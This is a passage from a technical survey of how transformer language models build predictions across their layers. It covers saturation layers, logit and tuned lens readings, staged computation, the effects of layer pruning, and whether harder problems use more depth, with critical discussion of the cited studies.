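| 10 | Paris | 1 | 0.79 |
| 11 | Paris | 1 | 0.86 |
| 12 | Paris | 1 | 0.81 |

"Paris" enters the top ten after layer 5 and ranks first after layer 6. After layer 7 it falls behind "Lyon", even though its probability rises, because the probability of "Lyon" rises more. Rank and probability can therefore move in opposite directions. "Paris" returns to first place after layer 8 and stays there. Its probability rises until layer 11 and then dips.

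The layer at which the final token takes first place for good is the saturation layer. If $\hat{v}_l$ is the top token after layer $l$ and $L$ is the last layer, then

$$l_{\mathrm{sat}} = \min\{\, l : \hat{v}_{l'} = \hat{v}_L \ \text{for all } l' \ge l \,\}$$

In the example, the saturation layer is layer 8, where "Paris" has less than half of its final probability. The leading token is therefore settled at saturation, but its probability can still change. The name "saturation" comes from a 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) calls the same layer the "settling layer", and Belrose and colleagues use "prediction depth". Since the definition compares each layer with the model's own output, wrong answers have a saturation layer too. Identifying the layer requires running the whole model, which is a problem for any method that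 tries to stop there.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives examples from a 12-layer model. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" leads from the first layer, and the last layer's MLP slightly lowers its probability. In another prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the eleventh layer. In a third, about the speed of light, "second" takes the lead in the twelfth.

In the same paper, the tuned lens ranked the correct next token first at some depth for 47% of positions across 204,800 tokens of text, but the final output did so for only 39%. The correct token therefore led and later lost its place at about 8% of positions. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, used the logit lens on questions that came with many documents to count the layers between the correct token's first lead and its final one. This gap was largest, on average,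 when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt, and smaller when it came first or last.

### Common words first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied what happens before saturation. They cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points and had four open models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) predict the next token. They used a tuned lens to find the top token after each layer, and sorted the tokens into four groups by how common they are in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, the next 90 make up 16 to 20%, the next 900 16 to 21%, and the remaining tens of thousands 35 to 40%.

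After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% at the output. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these common tokens, and almost all first-layer top tokens that were outside the 1,000 most common. Gupta and colleagues call this process "guess-then-refine". Early layers have gathered little context, so their predictions rely on word frequency, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context.

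The early guesses of common words may come from the tuned lens rather than the model. If an early state had no information about the next token, the tuned lens's best reading would be the average of all final outputs, with a very common word ranked first. That would look just like a guess based on word frequency. This could be happening, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's early-layer correction in Claude models is almost entirely a fixed offset. Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens, which has no such offset, and found the opposite pattern, with tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominating the early layers. They attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states. That is plausible, since most of the vocabulary is outside the 1,000 most common tokens and a meaningless reading would usually land there.

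Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does. But the lens is trained to match the final layer's output, so this match doesn't show whether a hidden state contains a guess or is empty. They also retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This is better evidence, because it makes it unlikely that common tokens rank high only because the loss overweights them. But the test covers only one token, and training on other common words may have also raised the probability of "the" if their columns in the unembedding matrix are similar.

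It is safer to conclude that early states contain only a little information about the next token that an affine map can decode. About 20% of the first layer's common-word readings in Pythia-6.9B matched the final prediction. A lens that always returned "the" would probably match less often, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5% of the text.

### Do easy words settle earlier?

Gupta and colleagues grouped predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 prefixes for each model and category. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark. They take this as a sign that models use fewer layers to predict easier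 tokens.

But the lens also shows function words by default, so a high match rate for them at an early layer is weak evidence of early resolution. Suppose that at layer 5 the lens shows "the" for 40 out of 100 prompts, and that "the" is the final prediction for 10 prompts, 9 of which are among those 40. The match rate for "the" is then 90%, but "the" is the final prediction for only 9 of the 40 prompts where the lens shows it.

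Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which each token last entered the top rank (its saturation layer) and found a similar pattern. This rules out the possibility that function words reach the top rank early and then lose it for many layers. But the lens may still show common words by default in early layers, and a default that no other token displaces would also have an early saturation layer. Testing this would require comparing prompts on which the lens shows the same common word at layer 5, and checking whether anything in the hidden state predicts when that word will remain the top token.

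This problem is less likely to affect the results on facts, since names are rarely among the most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues had the models complete prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" from MQuAKE, a dataset of about 9,200 facts, and kept the cases with correct answers. Single-token answers first reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. The first token of a longer answer reached it around layer 25 in both models. Later tokens reached it in much earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the averages were about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third.

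The fall from 27 to 12 makes sense because little else can follow "New York" in an answer about the Statue of Liberty, and the model can get "City" from the words just before it. It is harder to explain why the first token of a long answer takes longer than a one-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model already has to predict the rest of the name. Another explanation is that longer answers may be more obscure, since tokenizers give common names their own token and split rare ones.

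Their results on wrong answers fit the second explanation better. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 to find where each incorrect name ended. Later tokens still tended to need fewer layers than the first, but longer answers no longer took more layers than one-token answers. A wrong three-token name should require as much anticipation as a right one, so if anticipation caused the difference between longer and one-token answers, it should have remained. The difference would disappear if wrong answers tend to be well-known names that easily become the top prediction. Gupta and colleagues themselves suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort.

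### Multiple-choice options and a check on the lens

Multiple-choice questions have only a few valid answers, which makes it easier to see when the model identifies the valid options and when it picks one. Gupta and colleagues used four tasks, each with four worked examples in the prompt, including MMLU, an exam with the options A to D, and SST, a sentiment test with the answers "positive" and "negative". The valid options climbed into the top ranks in the first half of the network, then changed order among themselves in the second half. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

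Gupta and colleagues tested this case causally, without the lens. They ran a model on an SST question, copied the hidden state at the answer position after some layer, and pasted it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU exam question. The model still answered with a letter when the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a later one. The switch happened at a fairly definite depth.

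They compared that depth with the lens's estimate, defined as the first layer at which valid options fill the top four places for MMLU or the top two for SST. The two depths agreed well in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B the lens estimate was too late, because the criterion requires the exact option tokens and similar tokens still held top places after the model had narrowed its prediction to the right kind of answer. On SST, "Neutral", which was not an option, stayed in the top two, and on MMLU a lowercase letter sometimes took a place in the top four.

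The patching experiment gives good evidence that the set of possible answers becomes fixed partway through the layers. Before that point, later layers can still read the exam question from earlier positions and overwrite the pasted state. The experiment doesn't test Gupta and colleagues' claim that the model reasons among the options in the second half of the layers. One could test this by pasting a state from one MMLU question into another with a different correct letter, and finding the layer from which the model answers with the first question's letter. If that happened soon after the transition, the later switching of letters would be mostly noise in the readings. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) argues for such an early commitment, proposing that a model has a fixed layer after which the ranking of the answer options stays stable.

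### The order in which the runners-up settle

The top token often saturates several layers before the end. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) examined what the remaining layers do to the other top-ranked tokens. They extended saturation to any rank by defining the $k$-th saturation layer as the one from which the token at rank $k$ stays the same through the final layer. They measured these layers in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, on 60,000 tokens of news text. They used the logit lens because, they argued, a tuned lens learns to approximate the final output and so might hide changes among the lower ranks.

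On average, the top token settled first, then the second, and so on up to the fifth. To test whether this holds for individual predictions, Lioubashevski and colleagues compared the order of the saturation layers with the order of the ranks. For each pair of ranks, they counted an agreement ($C$) if the higher-ranked token settled first and a disagreement ($D$) if it settled later or in the same layer:

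$$\tau_{\mathrm{strict}} = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The coefficient is 1 if all the tokens settle strictly in order, and it averaged 0.187. A single prediction with that coefficient would have about 59% of pairs in order and 41% out of order or tied. The average was higher than in any of 1,000 random shuffles of the saturation layers, so the tendency is real. But it is weak, and about a third of predictions had a coefficient of zero or below. The sample left out every prediction whose top token settled in the last 15% of the layers, because too few layers would remain to analyse.

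An image classifier and the speech model Whisper showed the same tendency, with coefficients of 0.149 and 0.210. GPT2-XL with random weights also showed it, but more weakly (0.082). Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the ordering is built into the transformer architecture. They propose that the model performs a series of tasks, determining the top token first and then the second, and switches to the next task after completing each one.

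The untrained model suggests a simpler explanation. In many distributions, the largest values are far apart and the gaps shrink at lower ranks. If the upper tail of the logits is roughly exponential, for example, the average gap between ranks $k$ and $k+1$ is proportional to $1/k$. If the gap between first and second place averages 1.0, the gap between fourth and fifth averages 0.25, so a small late change to the logits will reorder fourth and fifth place far more often than first and second. The top token also can swap places only with tokens below it. Tokens would then settle roughly in order without any switch, with considerable disorder in individual cases, as in the data.

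As one of two pieces of evidence for the switch, Lioubashevski and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the hidden state alone how many of the top tokens had already settled. Its accuracy was 91.4% on GPT2-XL, against a chance level of 20%, and they balanced the data so that it couldn't rely on the layer number. A control with random vectors scored 20.6%. In the untrained model, accuracy was 86.1%, against a chance level of 33% because fewer ranks settled there. Hidden states clearly carry information about how far the ranking has settled, but that information might come just as well from a direction that tracks how strongly the top token leads as from a task counter.

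Their other evidence is an intervention on 200 pairs of positions. The model eventually predicted the same token at both positions in a pair, but the saturation layers were far apart, for example 25 and 40. They took a hidden state from the position that settled early and inserted it into the next layer at the position that settled late. States from before the early position's saturation layer almost never made the prediction settle where they were inserted, while states from that layer or later usually did. But these later states already have the shared token in first place, so inserting one transfers the answer along with any signal that marks it as final. The experiment can't separate the two, and one would expect the answer alone to produce a sharp step.

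Lower-ranked tokens that settle early may also be more likely to be correct. When the top token was wrong, the second-ranked token was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only in the last layer.

### Four proposed stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) examine what the layers do at each depth. They studied models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2) and hypothesize that computation passes through four stages.

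In the first few layers, *detokenization* joins tokens into words and names. Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and in Pythia 2.8B one early-layer attention head moves information from the earlier pieces of a split word to its last piece. *Feature engineering* then builds features that represent meaning. A simple classifier for whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences works best on states from the middle layers, even though the logit lens gives a very spread-out prediction there. From about the midpoint on, *prediction ensembling* turns these features into candidate tokens, and the entropy of the logit lens predictions falls steadily. In the last layers, *residual sharpening* removes leftover features and narrows the distribution further.

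The last two stages rest partly on two types of MLP neuron. Each neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Its direct effect on the logit of token $v$ is therefore proportional to

$$e_v = w_{\mathrm{out}} \cdot w_v$$

where $w_v$ is the token's column in the unembedding matrix. For most neurons these values spread fairly evenly around zero. For some, almost all the values are small but a few are extreme. If the extreme values are positive, the neuron raises the logits of a few particular tokens, and Lad and colleagues count it as a prediction neuron. If they are negative, it lowers them, and it counts as a suppression neuron. In GPT-2 XL, for instance, some neurons promote words ending in "-ing" and others push them down.

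Prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint of the network and become more common through the later layers. In the final few layers, their share declines and suppression neurons outnumber them, while the MLPs' outputs grow larger. This fits the idea that the network first promotes candidate tokens and then suppresses the unsuitable ones. But the neurons are labeled from their weights alone, so the labels show the direction of a neuron's direct effect, not how often it fires or whether the final prediction would change without it.

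Some of the evidence for the stages comes from interventions. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers, swapped neighbouring ones and repeated blocks of layers. The table shows those results alongside their observations of unmodified models.

| Stage | Observed in the unmodified model | Found by intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens | Deleting or swapping the first layer ruins predictions |
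| Feature engineering | Word meaning is easiest to decode; readings stay spread out | Predictions mostly survive deletion and swapping |
| Prediction ensembling | Entropy falls; prediction neurons increase | Predictions mostly survive deletion and swapping |
| Residual sharpening | Suppression neurons increase; MLP outputs grow | Repeating late layers lowers final entropy; swapping the last two layers ruins predictions in some models |

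Deleting layers therefore distinguishes the two ends of the network from the middle, but not feature engineering from prediction ensembling. The evidence for a boundary between those two stages comes from swapping adjacent layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the first half of the network, an MLP moved one place earlier produces output similar to that of the layer it displaced, so neighbouring layers seem to do overlapping work. This similarity drops sharply around the midpoint, and from then on each MLP's output depends more on which layer it is than on its position. The swaps are causal evidence that the layers' behaviour changes, but they don't show that it changes from building features to proposing tokens.

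The sharpening experiment shows more directly that late layers concentrate probability. When Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers from the second half of a model twice, the final distribution had lower entropy than in the normal model. Repeating earlier layers had less effect. But the repeated block includes attention heads and all its neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from suppression. Switching off only the suppression neurons would test that.

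The fall in entropy from the midpoint also depends on the logit lens, and part of it could come from hidden states turning towards the directions that the unembedding reads. The figures in *Darkness Visible* suggest that this turning doesn't explain all of the fall. With the tuned lens, which corrects for it, most of the gain in correct top tokens still came in the second half of the 12-layer model. Their share rose from 9.0% to 12.6% over the first five layers, and then to 37.3% by the eleventh.

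Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can perform the functions of several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) use a later version with three stages, in which layers mix information across tokens, compress it and then refine the prediction. They studied models that run the same block of layers several times and found that the stages often repeat within every pass. Ouro, a model trained with loops from the start, divides the work in each pass much as the Llama models do over their whole depth. Huginn-0125 doesn't divide the work like any ordinary model, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to its repeated normalization of the residual stream.

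### Examples learned late settle late

Saturation layers also vary between examples within the same task. Belrose and colleagues asked whether this variation reflects how hard each example is. They measured difficulty independently, using the training step from which the model's top answer to an example stops changing. This applies the idea of saturation to successive training checkpoints instead of successive layers.

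Measured with the tuned lens, examples that Pythia 12B learned later in training also tended to settle in later layers on all 11 multiple-choice tasks tested. This result compares when the model learned each example, computed from 143 saved versions, with the example's saturation layer in the finished model. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.16 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, to 0.66 on PiQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on 8 of the 11 tasks. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens, so a study that used only the logit lens could have reached the opposite conclusion.

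The two measures more likely reflect how close the model's decision is than how difficult the question is. Neither takes account of whether the answer is right. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning with four options, the correlation was 0.50 even though Pythia 12B answered only 21.4% of the questions correctly, which is below chance. If two options end up with nearly equal logits, a small change can swap them, whether it comes from one more layer or from another thousand training steps. If closeness is the common factor, Belrose and colleagues' result would show that close decisions settle late, but not whether harder problems use more layers. One test would be to compare examples with the same final margin. If the correlation persisted, depth would be measuring something beyond the closeness of the decision.

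## Where a prediction becomes final: evidence from removing layers

Even if a lens ranks "Paris" first from layer 50 of an 80-layer model onward, the model may still need its last 30 layers. Those layers can raise or lower the probability of "Paris", and they may matter for predictions at later positions or on other prompts. To test whether a model needs its later layers, researchers remove some and measure how much worse the model performs.

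Researchers remove layers in three ways, which test different claims. Truncation stops the model after a chosen layer, such as layer 50, and decodes that layer's state directly, as the logit lens does. This tests whether the state already works as an output, though part of the drop in performance comes from readout miscalibration. Skipping omits one layer during a run and passes the altered state through the rest. This tests how much that layer contributes to an otherwise intact network, though later layers may partly compensate for its absence. Layer pruning removes layers permanently, often followed by retraining, to test whether a shorter model can do the task. If the shorter model succeeds only after retraining, the removed layers may still have contributed to the original model's predictions, because the remaining layers can learn to replace them during retraining.

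### How many layers a model can lose

The starting point for much of this work is a pruning study from 2024. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. They reasoned that a block of layers can go if the hidden state leaves it pointing in nearly the same direction as when it entered. They measured this with the angular distance between the state entering layer $l$ and the state $n$ layers later:

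$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 for identical directions, about 0.10 for a cosine similarity of 0.95, and 0.5 for directions at right angles. Gromov and colleagues averaged the distance over many texts, using the last token of each because only its state depends on the whole text. For each block size $n$, they deleted the block with the smallest distance and connected the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model by briefly fine-tuning it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, training small added matrices while keeping the original weights frozen.

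Accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. It fell after 45 to 55% of the layers were removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, showed the same pattern. Healing raised these scores only modestly.

Healing mattered much more for ordinary next-token prediction. Without it, the loss on web text jumped to about the level of random guessing near the point where MMLU collapsed. With it, the loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even at that point. The two measures differ because an MMLU score changes only when a different letter becomes the most probable, while the loss changes whenever the probability of the correct token does. The deleted layers were therefore improving predictions in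 ways that don't show up in MMLU scores. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) is consistent with this. It finds that most layers make similar, incremental updates, yet the part of the loss that depends on depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the depth would about halve that part.

In Llama-2-70B, removing any number of layers lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper ones carry out more complicated computations. HellaSwag is multiple-choice, like MMLU, so the answer format alone can't explain why accuracy fell sooner on HellaSwag.

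### Why the last layer is spared

Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that deletes the deepest layers but always keeps the last one. After healing, it worked almost as well as choosing the block by angular distance. Without healing, question-answering accuracy fell quickly to near chance. They kept the last layer because blocks that included it had the largest, or nearly the largest, angular distances in most models. The last layer changes the hidden state's direction far more than its neighbours do, and its output goes straight to the unembedding, so no later layer can compensate for removing it.

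The last layer matters less when the model doesn't have to predict a token. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) turned four models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters into text encoders, which represent a whole text as one vector for uses such as search. They removed layers from the end of each model and trained the rest for 1,000 steps. Removing up to 30% of the layers had almost no effect on quality. Before any training, the states in the second half of each network worked best several layers before the end and got worse in the final layers. This suggests that the last layers convert a general representation into the form needed for next-token prediction.

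The small angular distances among the other deep layers are weaker evidence of redundancy than they look. Suppose each layer adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to everything added before, and ignore the embedding. After $l$ layers the sum has length proportional to $\sqrt{l}$, and the cosine similarity between neighbouring states is

$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}$$

The angular distance between the states after layers 4 and 5 is then 0.15, and the distance between those after layers 60 and 61 is 0.04. Layer 61 adds as much new information as layer 5, but the distance is smaller because the vector it adds to is longer.

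Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the similarity between all pairs of layers to calculate an effective number of distinct states. If the additions from a model's $L$ layers are equally large and unrelated to each other, this number is $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. In 15 of the 16 models they measured, the number was 20 to 44% below this value. They attribute most of the gap to correlations between the layers' additions and warn against interpreting it as unused depth. Still, the later layers receive a normalized state, so a small change in direction is also a small change in their input. This helps explain why deep layers are easier to remove even if each one adds something new.

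### Does the decision arrive at one layer?

The sudden fall in accuracy suggests that pruning eventually removes something specific. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, looked for it in Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B. They first showed that the overall similarity between a pruned model's hidden states and the full model's is a poor guide to its accuracy. When they removed half the layers of Llama3-8B, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, collapsed. The average hidden state at its last remaining layer still resembled layer 24 of the full model, but the state at the position that produces the answer resembled the much earlier layer 9.

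They therefore tracked the answer itself, applying the logit lens at each layer. Their decision margin is the logit of the correct option $c$ minus that of its strongest rival, averaged over $N$ questions:

$$\mathrm{DM}(l) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl( z_{i,c} - \max_{j \neq c} z_{i,j} \Bigr)$$

The formula for this gap uses logits, although they describe it in the introduction as a gap in probability. They also recorded option frequency, the share of questions on which each option ranks first at a given layer.

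The decision margin was negative in the early layers and then rose sharply through zero. Shi and colleagues call this crossing the transition point, and it came at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. In Llama3-8B, the same option led on nearly every question up to about layer 13, and the leading option varied more between layers 13 and 18. After the transition, each option led about as often as it was the correct answer.

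Shi and colleagues then removed one layer at a time, always the one that changed the hidden state's direction least, and recomputed these changes after each removal. The first layers removed this way came after the transition point, and losing them shrank the margin but left it positive, so the model kept choosing correctly. When pruning reached the layers before the transition, the margin stayed negative through to the output and accuracy collapsed. Fine-tuning partly restored the transition in Llama3-8B with 12 of its 32 layers removed, but not with 13 or 14 removed.

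Across pairs of models and tasks, the transition layer and the share of layers the model could lose before collapsing had a correlation of −0.96. This is less impressive than it sounds because the transition points listed above form two groups, with the Llama models at 18 and 19 and Qwen3-4B at 30. A single difference between the two model families, whatever its cause, could produce most of the correlation. Gromov and colleagues also found that Qwen models of an earlier generation collapsed sooner than the others, and linked this to unusually similar shallow layers. A stronger test would compare many models with transitions spread over the whole range of depths, or tasks with different transition points within one model.

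### What an average margin can show

Shi and colleagues conclude from the sharp rise that decisions emerge at a particular depth rather than gradually. But the average margin can cross zero without any decision changing. Suppose three questions have margins of +1, +1 and −5 after layer 17, and +1, +1 and −1 after layer 18. The average rises from −1 to about +0.3, yet the model still gets the first two questions right and the third wrong.

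A language model can also have information about the answer while its average decision margin is negative. If the logits of four options were pure noise, the correct option's logit would on average be below the largest of the other three. The gap would be about 0.85 standard deviations for independent, normally distributed logits. If the correct option then gradually gained an advantage, the average margin in this simple model would reach zero only when that option already had the largest logit on about half the questions, twice the rate of guessing. Much of the decision may therefore have formed during the phase that Shi and colleagues call silent.

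The lens could also account for part of the rise. If the option letters become decodable only after layer 15, the margins can grow quickly after that layer even if the preference formed earlier.

A sharp jump in the average margin at a layer shows that the margin grew a lot there on at least some questions. But studying individual decisions would require the margin for each question. One could then align the curves at the layer where each question's leading option last changes, and check whether the margin typically jumps at that layer or crosses zero gradually.

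Removing single layers gives more direct evidence, though for a narrower claim. In Llama3-8B, Shi and colleagues compared the removal of layer 17, just before the transition, with the removal of layers 16, 18 and 19. The accuracies after removal, in percent, were:

| Task | Without 16 | Without 17 | Without 18 | Without 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 82.8 | 72.3 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 92.8 | 84.7 | 91.2 | 93.1 |
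| HellaSwag | 68.5 | 47.4 | 65.0 | 71.9 |
| MMLU | 64.4 | 57.0 | 61.4 | 64.7 |
| PIQA | 80.3 | 80.6 | 80.9 | 79.9 |
| WinoGrande | 57.2 | 58.1 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| BoolQ | 77.9 | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |

Layer 17 clearly matters on the first four tasks. But removing layer 16, which also comes before the transition, did little harm, so the results are better evidence for one important layer than for a fragile early phase. The first four tasks usually have four answer options, while removing layer 17 made almost no difference on the other three, which have two. The layer may do something specific to choosing among several labelled options, such as matching each letter to its content. An experiment could test this by relabelling the options or reducing their number.

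Shi and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden states and found that noise added before the transition changed the margin much more than noise added after it. This result only weakly supports a special early phase, because noise added at an earlier layer passes through more layers and can disturb more of the computation.

### Late layers and future tokens

Multiple-choice tests measure a single prediction, so they can miss a layer's effect on later tokens, which depend on earlier hidden states through attention. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found layers that mattered for predicting the current token but had little effect on later ones.

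In one experiment, researchers ran a language model on ten GSM8K problems, skipping one layer at a time. They measured how much the later layers' additions changed relative to their normal size, and how far the output probabilities moved. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the layers above it computed, but changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers thus seem to adjust the output largely independently of one another, whereas early layers build on each other's results.

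To isolate the effect on later text, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the changes at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later computations, except for a few layers at the very top, and affected later predictions much less than skipping an early layer did. Logit lens readings start to approach the final distribution at about the same depth where the influence on future tokens fades. By the middle of this model, most of the information that later positions use from a token has been computed, but the prediction of the next token is still changing.

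The pattern was similar in the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and, less strongly, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers also had less effect on future predictions, but the early layers seemed to gather information independently, and the model began to combine information across positions only around layer 40.

In these experiments the text was fixed, so skipping a layer could affect later positions only through hidden states. When a model generates text, a late layer can also change the chosen token, which becomes part of the input for all later predictions. A layer with no measurable effect on future tokens in these experiments can therefore still change the rest of a generated answer.

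### Do harder problems use more layers?

If late layers refine the current prediction, harder problems might depend on them more. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at future positions. The score rises if the later layers become more important. It didn't rise as competition maths problems got harder or as MQuAKE questions required more steps, in tests with 20 examples at each level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks from HellaSwag through GSM8K to AIME24, a high-school maths competition. It also finds that Qwen-2.5 models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not use significantly more depth than their counterparts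 without this training.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more depth as complexity grows, because determiners become the top-ranked prediction at much earlier layers than nouns. This result and the depth score could both be right. Gupta and colleagues measured when the final token becomes readable and compared types of token, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured which layers influence later positions and compared whole problems. A model could run the same computation on every token, which would keep the depth score constant, even if "the" became readable at an early layer and "Paris" at a late one.

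The depth score could also miss extra computation on hard problems. It counts only effects on future positions, which Csordás and colleagues found to be small for the second half of the network. If a hard question required more computation in late layers to choose the current token, the score would barely change. Averaging over tokens could also hide the extra computation, because most tokens in a difficult solution are easy. If 5 tokens out of 100 needed 20 more layers each, the average would rise by one layer.

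Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided both problems by testing models on short stories about families. Each story states a chain of 2 to 10 relations, for example that Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with one word. The length of the chain sets the difficulty, and the model gives its whole answer at a single position. They applied the logit lens to models of up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories at each length.

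In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also poor at the task, so there were few correct answers whose timing could be compared. The contrast between larger and smaller models may therefore be partly due to ability rather than size.

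Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to trace information through the network. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", then restored the original hidden state at a single position and layer to see whether the original answer returned. In longer stories, information about the changed relation generally began to spread to other positions at an earlier layer. On average, it also reached the last position earlier, but not in stories with more varied relations. Pretrained models thus seem to start combining information in earlier layers when there is more of it, which is a different adaptation from postponing the answer to a later layer.

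Fine-tuning on the task produced clearer evidence. When Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, answers to longer chains became readable at later layers, especially in the larger models, but the models lost their general language ability. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept that ability, but answers to easy and hard stories became readable through the lens at similar depths. Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers for harder problems, but the need to predict all kinds of text may limit how far they do so. Csordás and colleagues found less change when they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. The tokens just before the answer mattered in deeper layers than before, but the researchers found little sign that the model solved problems step by step across its layers.

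The current evidence suggests that some predictions become readable at earlier layers than others, and that in a few pretrained models the layer depends on the number of reasoning steps. None of these studies shows that a pretrained model generally uses its late layers only for hard problems.

### Pruning and long reasoning

Arguments that layers are redundant often rely on benchmarks with short answers. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. They removed one to three layers using ShortGPT, reverse-order pruning and LaCo. ShortGPT deletes the layers that change the hidden state's direction least, reverse-order pruning deletes the deepest layers but keeps the last, and LaCo merges neighbouring layers. They then measured test-time scaling, the gain in accuracy from letting a model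 generate more reasoning before it answers.

When Wang and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B with ShortGPT, its MMLU score fell gradually, but its accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME24 fell much faster. Their detailed results show a milder decline after the loss of one layer than the collapse described in their introduction. Averaged over the three layer-removal methods, Qwen3-8B with one layer removed solved 35% of the problems when allowed 512 tokens of reasoning and 45% when allowed 8,192. With two layers removed, it solved 8% and 15%. The worst damage therefore came from removing a second layer, when less than 6% of the model's 36 layers were gone. s1.1-7B was more fragile, and losing one layer substantially reduced its gains from longer reasoning.

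One reason is that small errors have more chances to matter in a long text. Suppose pruning makes the model pick a token that ruins the answer once in 1,000 tokens. A one-token answer would be ruined only 0.1% of the time, but a chain of 8,192 tokens would avoid such an error only about 0.03% of the time. This exaggerates the effect, because real models can notice and correct mistakes. Length alone also doesn't always cause a collapse. When Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B reason step by step before answering MMLU questions, accuracy still stayed fairly flat under pruning.

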